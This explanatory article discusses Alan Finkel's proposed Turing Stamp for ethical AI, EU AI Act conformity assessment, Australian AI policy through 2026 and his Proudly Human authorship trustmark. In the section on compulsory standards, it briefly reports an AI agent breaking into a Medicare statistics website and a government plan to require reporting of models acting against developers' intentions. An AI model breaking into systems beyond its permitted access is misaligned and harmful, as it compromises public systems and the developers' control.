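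Under ISO/IEC 42001, the agency could ask the supplier for a certificate. It would need to check the certificate's scope, which might cover only some of the company's offices or activities, and ask separately for test results on the tool. The agency could also seek certification for its own use of AI, which Finkel's scheme did not cover.

EU law would apply if the supplier also sold the tool to, for example, a ministry in a member state. The tool would fall under the high-risk rules, which do not cover software that only schedules interviews or confirms a professional licence. The European Commission gives a very similar product as an example of a high-risk system. The tool would count as high-risk even though recruiters can overrule it, because its rankings are a primary input to their decisions. Employment is one of the seven self-assessment areas, so the supplier could apply the CE marking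 without an outside check. The ministry, as a public body, would also have to assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

If the supplier puts the tool on the market before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change its design, the high-risk rules will not apply to sales to private employers. Tools intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, so the ministry could have an unassessed tool for more than two and a half years after the rules begin.

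Finkel's original plan required more independence than the EU does. He wanted outside auditors even for a home assistant, while the EU will let a company assess its own software for deciding who gets an interview. But the EU rules are compulsory, and authorities with legal powers enforce them. A national authority would normally supervise the company, but the Commission's AI Office would do so if the company had built the tool on its own general-purpose AI model. The Office could enter the company's premises in the EU, examine its data and order it to explain the system. If a company refused to cooperate with a Turing auditor, the auditor could only have withheld the stamp. For a rejected applicant, the EU's approach is probably better if authorities use their powers, but worse if they rarely do, because then nobody outside the company will have examined the tool.

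### What auditors need to see, and how long their findings last

Auditors could learn a fair amount about the recruitment tool from outside by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and checking whether the ranking changes. They would need the training data and records of the supplier's own tests to find out whether the supplier had trained the tool on years of hiring decisions that favoured men, or whether similar problems might appear in jobs they had not tested.

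The AI Act sets out in unusual detail what an assessor can access, but only where a notified body is involved. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the assessor can have full access to the training, validation and testing data, as far as its task requires. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and must run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It may examine the trained model, including its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), only when all other reasonable means have failed and it has given its reasons. Trade secret law still applies. The assessor can also visit the places where the provider designs and tests the system.

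Finkel's auditors could have made similar access a condition of the stamp, but a company that disliked the condition could have left the scheme. Many suppliers could not have met it, because they build their products on other companies' models. Under the Omnibus, a company that supplies a model for use in a high-risk system must have a written agreement to give the system's provider the information and technical access needed to comply, and can be fined if it does not. A voluntary Australian scheme would have had no power over an overseas model supplier that had never applied for the stamp.

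Updates can also make audit findings out of date. If an app changes every five weeks, as in Finkel's example, it goes through about ten versions between yearly audits and about thirty during a three-year ISO certificate. A finding about the accuracy or fairness of one version may not hold for the next, although a finding about the company's procedures may well still hold if they include testing each release.

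The EU requires a new conformity assessment when an update is a "substantial modification". *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The supplier would probably need a new assessment if the recruitment tool began to score video interviews as well as written applications, but not if the tool continued to learn from new applications within limits set out in the original documentation.

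This avoids a full assessment for every minor update, but it depends on someone recognising the updates that matter. When a notified body is involved, the provider must report any change that could affect compliance, and the body decides what to do about it. A provider that assesses itself makes that decision alone, and has a commercial reason to call a change minor. Finkel's insistence on outside auditors would have been most useful here if his scheme had required companies to report updates. Without that requirement, a product could have kept the stamp after changes that no auditor had seen.

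### Legal remedies for a misused stamp

The Turing Stamp would have been voluntary, but misusing it would have been illegal. The Australian Consumer Law prohibits misleading or deceptive conduct in trade, and specifically prohibits false claims that a product or company has an approval it lacks. A company that displayed the stamp without a certificate, or kept it after losing one, would have broken both rules. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) could have taken the company to court, and customers or competitors could have sued for resulting losses. In November 2022 Parliament raised the maximum penalty for such false claims to at least A$50 million for a company, so the penalty for falsely displaying the stamp could exceed many fines under the AI Act.

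A company that had a valid certificate but behaved badly would be harder to pursue. A court would have to decide what an ordinary buyer would understand the stamp to mean. A company could dispute the meaning of "ethical AI" more easily than that of a specific claim such as "auditors tested this product for racial bias in March", which is either true or false. The certifier could also be liable if it promised yearly checks and did not make them, much as American regulators alleged TRUSTe had done.

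The scheme's owner could have gained more control by registering the stamp as a certification trade mark, which shows that goods or services meet a standard. Under the Trade Marks Act 1995, the owner must file rules that set out the requirements for certification, how assessors will test for them, what qualifications the assessors need, and how to resolve disputes. The ACCC must approve the rules, and can do so only if it is satisfied that the assessors will be competent and the rules will not harm the public. The owner can then sue anyone who uses the mark without permission. Registering the Turing Stamp this way would have required its owner to settle most of what Finkel left open, and the ACCC would have checked the answers. But a certification trade mark applies to goods and services, so it would have suited his product audit better than a general finding that a company was ethical.

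These remedies deal only with false claims and unauthorised use of the mark, so they would not have made a company behave ethically. They would also have done little for the rejected job applicant, who bought nothing and probably never saw the stamp. Anti-discrimination law would offer that applicant a more direct remedy.

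## Whether the proposal influenced Australian policy

No Australian government has adopted the Turing Certificate. The clearest sign of its influence on official work is a passage in the Australian Human Rights Commission's 2021 report. Several other policies resemble parts of it, but this is weak evidence of influence because governments, companies and standards bodies in many countries were already discussing ethical principles and certification for AI by 2018.

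### From the 2018 Budget to the standards roadmap

The federal Budget of 8 May 2018 gave A$29.9 million over four years to AI. The money covered a national ethics framework, a technology roadmap, a standards framework, research projects and scholarships. Finkel's World Economic Forum article came out on 12 May and he gave the CEDA speech on 18 May, so neither can have caused the funding.

Finkel could have influenced the Budget in other ways. He had publicly suggested the Asimov stamp the previous November, and he was deputy chair of Innovation and Science Australia, a government advisory board that had urged ministers to build up the country's AI abilities. But the board argued for AI research and skills in general, and the Budget did not fund a certificate.

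In April 2019, the government released a discussion paper for the ethics framework, written by Data61, the digital research arm of the national science agency CSIRO. The paper offered draft principles and tools for putting them into practice, such as industry standards, which could include certification. The final principles came out that November without a certification scheme.

In 2019 the government also paid Standards Australia to consult on AI standards, as Farthing and colleagues record. Standards Australia issued a discussion paper that year and a roadmap in March 2020. The roadmap was mainly about giving Australians more influence in the international committee that later produced ISO/IEC 42001. It also proposed a hub where standards writers, certification bodies and companies could try out faster ways of making AI standards, but it did not recommend a national mark for ethical AI.

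Five months later, in August 2020, Finkel told an audience that he had recommended the certificate in discussions with Standards Australia, and that "some tentative steps in the right direction" had followed. He did not say what the steps were or who had taken them. The roadmap, which could fairly be called tentative, is the most likely candidate, given its date and his mention of Standards Australia.

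Standards Australia has since adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as an Australian standard. According to its *Training course ISO/IEC 42001*, it also worked with the Australian National University on an online module about the standard. Australian companies can therefore get the organisational half of the certification Finkel wanted, but the standard came from an international committee, and the idea of certifying management systems is decades older than his proposal.

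### The Human Rights Commission's recommendation

Farthing and colleagues credited the Turing Stamp to Finkel and supported voluntary standards and certification for "AI-informed decision making", which they discussed in areas such as government services, recruitment and criminal justice. They reasoned that certification could make developers consider human rights early in a system's life.

Instead of recommending the stamp itself, they asked the government in Recommendation 14 to convene a taskforce, led by an independent body, to advise on standards and certification, among other things. The taskforce would consider whether the standards should have legal force, and whether to set up a certification scheme based on self-regulation or co-regulation. Under co-regulation, industry develops or runs the rules and legislation makes them enforceable. A co-regulatory scheme could have given auditors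 the legal backing that Finkel's plan lacked. The taskforce idea also attracted wider support than certification did, including from the Actuaries Institute, which opposed a general AI certificate.

This is good evidence that Finkel's idea reached policymakers, but weaker evidence that it persuaded them. By his own account, Finkel had advised the project from the beginning, so the Commission would have known about the stamp even if no submission had raised it. The Commission also supported his method for a different purpose. Finkel had limited his scheme to low-risk consumer products, while the Commission was considering decisions about people's jobs, benefits and liberty, areas where he had said a voluntary scheme would be unsuitable.

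The recommendation had little effect. The Commission had suggested that a new AI Safety Commissioner could lead the taskforce, but the government did not create that office. The nearest thing to the taskforce was a temporary expert group, which the government appointed in February 2024 to advise on compulsory safeguards for high-risk AI.

### Voluntary guidance and the abandoned guardrails

In September 2024 the government published two lists of ten "guardrails", or safety requirements, for organisations that develop or use AI. One list was in the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, and the other was in a proposals paper on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. The first nine guardrails were nearly the same in both lists and included testing, human oversight and record-keeping. The tenth voluntary guardrail was to consult the people affected by an organisation's AI. The tenth mandatory guardrail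 would have required a conformity assessment to demonstrate and certify compliance. The developer, an independent assessor or a government body might have carried out this assessment.

The mandatory version was the closest the government had come to Finkel's audit, but it would have applied only to high-risk systems and had little in common with a voluntary stamp for smartphone apps. The assessment was meant to satisfy regulators, and the paper did not propose a trustmark for shoppers.

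The government did not go ahead with the proposal. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* notes that in August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended against mandatory guardrails because it feared they would discourage innovation. It preferred to rely on existing laws that apply to any technology. The Guidance for AI Adoption, released that October, was again voluntary.

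The National AI Plan of December 2025 also relied mainly on existing law. It encouraged businesses to indicate when they had used AI to create or alter content, but Information Age's *National AI plan takes light touch regulatory approach* reports that it did not require them to. Such labels show readers where an article or picture came from, but they do not help buyers judge whether the company behind an AI product has behaved well, and no auditor needs to check them.

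As late as April 2026, the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) described the aim as giving Australians "the confidence to adopt AI responsibly", partly through continuing review of the law. Finkel had also wanted to build public confidence, but by giving people a way to tell suppliers apart. Under the voluntary guidance of 2024 and 2025, a company that followed every recommendation received no official mark, so it had less to gain commercially than a holder of the Turing Stamp would have had.

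### Compulsory standards and the Medicare breach

The policy changed in July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a set of Australian Standards for AI that would be "clear, consistent and mandatory", in a speech reported by the University of Sydney (2026). Albanese, Ayres and Charlton said in *AI in Australia's interests* that they expected to legislate early in 2027. Most of the detail concerned large data centres, which would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid and use water efficiently. The ministers also promised that companies would not be able to train AI on Australian creative work without the artist's control. These standards are legal duties for large companies and would not help a buyer compare two home assistants.

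Later that month the government announced consumer safety priorities, which were closer to Finkel's subject. It planned to examine whether consumer law dealt adequately with shops that use surveillance to set prices and with AI agents that buy things for people. It also planned a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies. Finkel had offered the stamp and the Golden Rule for these problems, but the government was considering changes to the law. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) records that a parliamentary committee on AI was also appointed in August.

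A security breach then pushed the government towards outside inspection. On 18 June an AI agent developed by OpenAI broke into a public website for Medicare statistics, and the company did not tell the government until September. On 10 November Albanese announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), the legislated standards would apply to every company that wants to operate in Australia with frontier AI (the most advanced models). These companies would have to maintain security throughout development and use, manage serious risks, and quickly report incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions.

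Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would assess the models independently. The regulator could penalise a company that refused the checks. The government also accepted a recommendation to consider a new criminal offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harm done by its model.

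| Policy | Is it compulsory? | Does it include an outside assessment? | Is there an audited public mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary AI Safety Standard, 2024 | No | Not as a condition of using it | No |
| Proposed mandatory guardrails, 2024 | It would have been for high-risk AI | It was one option | None proposed |
| Guidance for AI Adoption, 2025 | No | Not as a condition of using it | No |
| National AI Plan, 2025 | It added no general AI law | No | No |
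| Standards planned in November 2026 | Yes, for frontier AI companies | Yes, by the AI Safety Institute | None announced |

The November plan shares Finkel's view that a company should not be the only judge of its own AI, and it would examine both the models and the company's conduct. It differs from his scheme in almost every other way. The assessors would work for the government, companies could opt out only by leaving the market, and the rules would cover the most powerful models instead of low-risk products. Ministers presented the plan as a response to the Medicare breach, which is a much more direct explanation for it than Finkel's 2018 speech.

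The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people capable of testing the models, and how anyone would know they were capable. Legal powers do not solve this problem, which is much the same as the one the Digital Industry Group had raised about certification.

### Government purchasing

Finkel's idea of favouring certified suppliers in public contracts needed no new legislation, since a government can set conditions for what it buys.

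Existing procurement rules would have suited the Turing Certificate well. For larger contracts, a federal agency that applies a standard must make reasonable enquiries about whether the supplier complies, including gathering evidence of certification. If the certificate had existed, an agency could have written its standard into a tender and asked bidders for proof. Since 2023, agencies have been able to do this with ISO/IEC 42001.

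The main federal AI rules for agencies do not make certification a general condition of selling AI to the government. A policy in force since September 2024 requires most agencies to name officials responsible for AI and publish statements about how they use it, and a revised version added assessments of the effects of particular uses. The government has also published model contract clauses that let an agency demand information from an AI supplier and control how the supplier uses AI in its work. These measures make each agency responsible for checking its own purchases, so several departments could each spend money investigating the same tool, and a shared certificate would have spared them some of this work.

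### Proudly Human

Finkel eventually created a trustmark without the government. The Bookseller's *Proudly Human founder* names him as founder and executive chairman of Proudly Human, which certifies that people, not AI, made creative work. Proudly Human (2026) announced in April that it had certified the podcasts, books and training of Manager Tools, a management training company. It had already certified a newspaper columnist and a digital publisher. In July it verified *Maps of Hope*, a collection of Pope Leo XIV's speeches and messages on education and AI, along with the other contributors' chapters.

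Schwartz (2026), in *My Certified Organic, Biodynamic, Wildcrafted, Cold-pressed, Unfiltered Novel*, recounts Finkel's explanation of the idea. In the first half of 2023, Finkel was about to publish a book on renewable energy and worried that readers would think ChatGPT had helped write it. He had the publisher print a declaration that AI had no role in writing the book beyond web searching. He then decided that an author's word was not enough and that readers needed an independent check as trustworthy as organic certification for tomatoes.

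This account of the venture's origin begins five years after the Turing Certificate, but the reasoning is very similar. Both times, Finkel started from the problem that buyers cannot inspect the product, rejected self-certification and took food labels as his model. Proudly Human compares its mark to fair-trade certification and calls it a "trust mark", a term also used in the title of *Trust Mark with Alan Finkel* (2026), a podcast episode from the Australian think tank Per Capita. However, the Turing Stamp would have identified AI that people could trust, whereas the new mark identifies work that AI did not create.

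The standard is also much more specific than anything Finkel proposed in 2018. Authors may use AI for research, spelling, grammar and editorial suggestions, but not to generate paragraphs or chapters. They sign a declaration, upload the manuscript for analysis, and can appeal if it fails. BriefGlance's *Human-Certified* (2026) describes further steps, including an identity check, several AI detection tools, and later audits to check that nobody has substantially changed a certified ebook with AI. It gives the fee as US$10 for a first book, while Schwartz reports $99.

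Finkel and his chief executive, Trevor Woods, told Schwartz they were confident that the method was right 99% of the time. If the test were that accurate for both human and AI writing, and 10 of every 1,000 submitted manuscripts were AI-written, it would correctly flag about 10 manuscripts and wrongly flag about 10 of the 990 written by humans. About half the flagged authors would be innocent, so the quality of the appeals process matters a great deal.

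Outsiders cannot easily check the 99% figure, because the company keeps its method secret to stop people from gaming it. Finkel gave Schwartz the example of a philosopher who submitted one essay of his own and one by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which he had carefully trained to imitate him. The system identified the imitation, which is impressive but is only one test. The company also charges the authors it judges, a conflict of interest that Finkel's 2018 scheme could have had as well.

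Proudly Human is voluntary, which limits it much as it would have limited the Turing Certificate. At a Melbourne event reported in ACU's *Australia's former Chief Scientist says AI a threat to human creativity*, Finkel said that everyone has "a fundamental right" to know whether a person or an AI created a book, song or video. But the new mark can give audiences that information only about work whose creators apply and pass. A novel without the mark might be AI-written, or its author might never have heard of the scheme.
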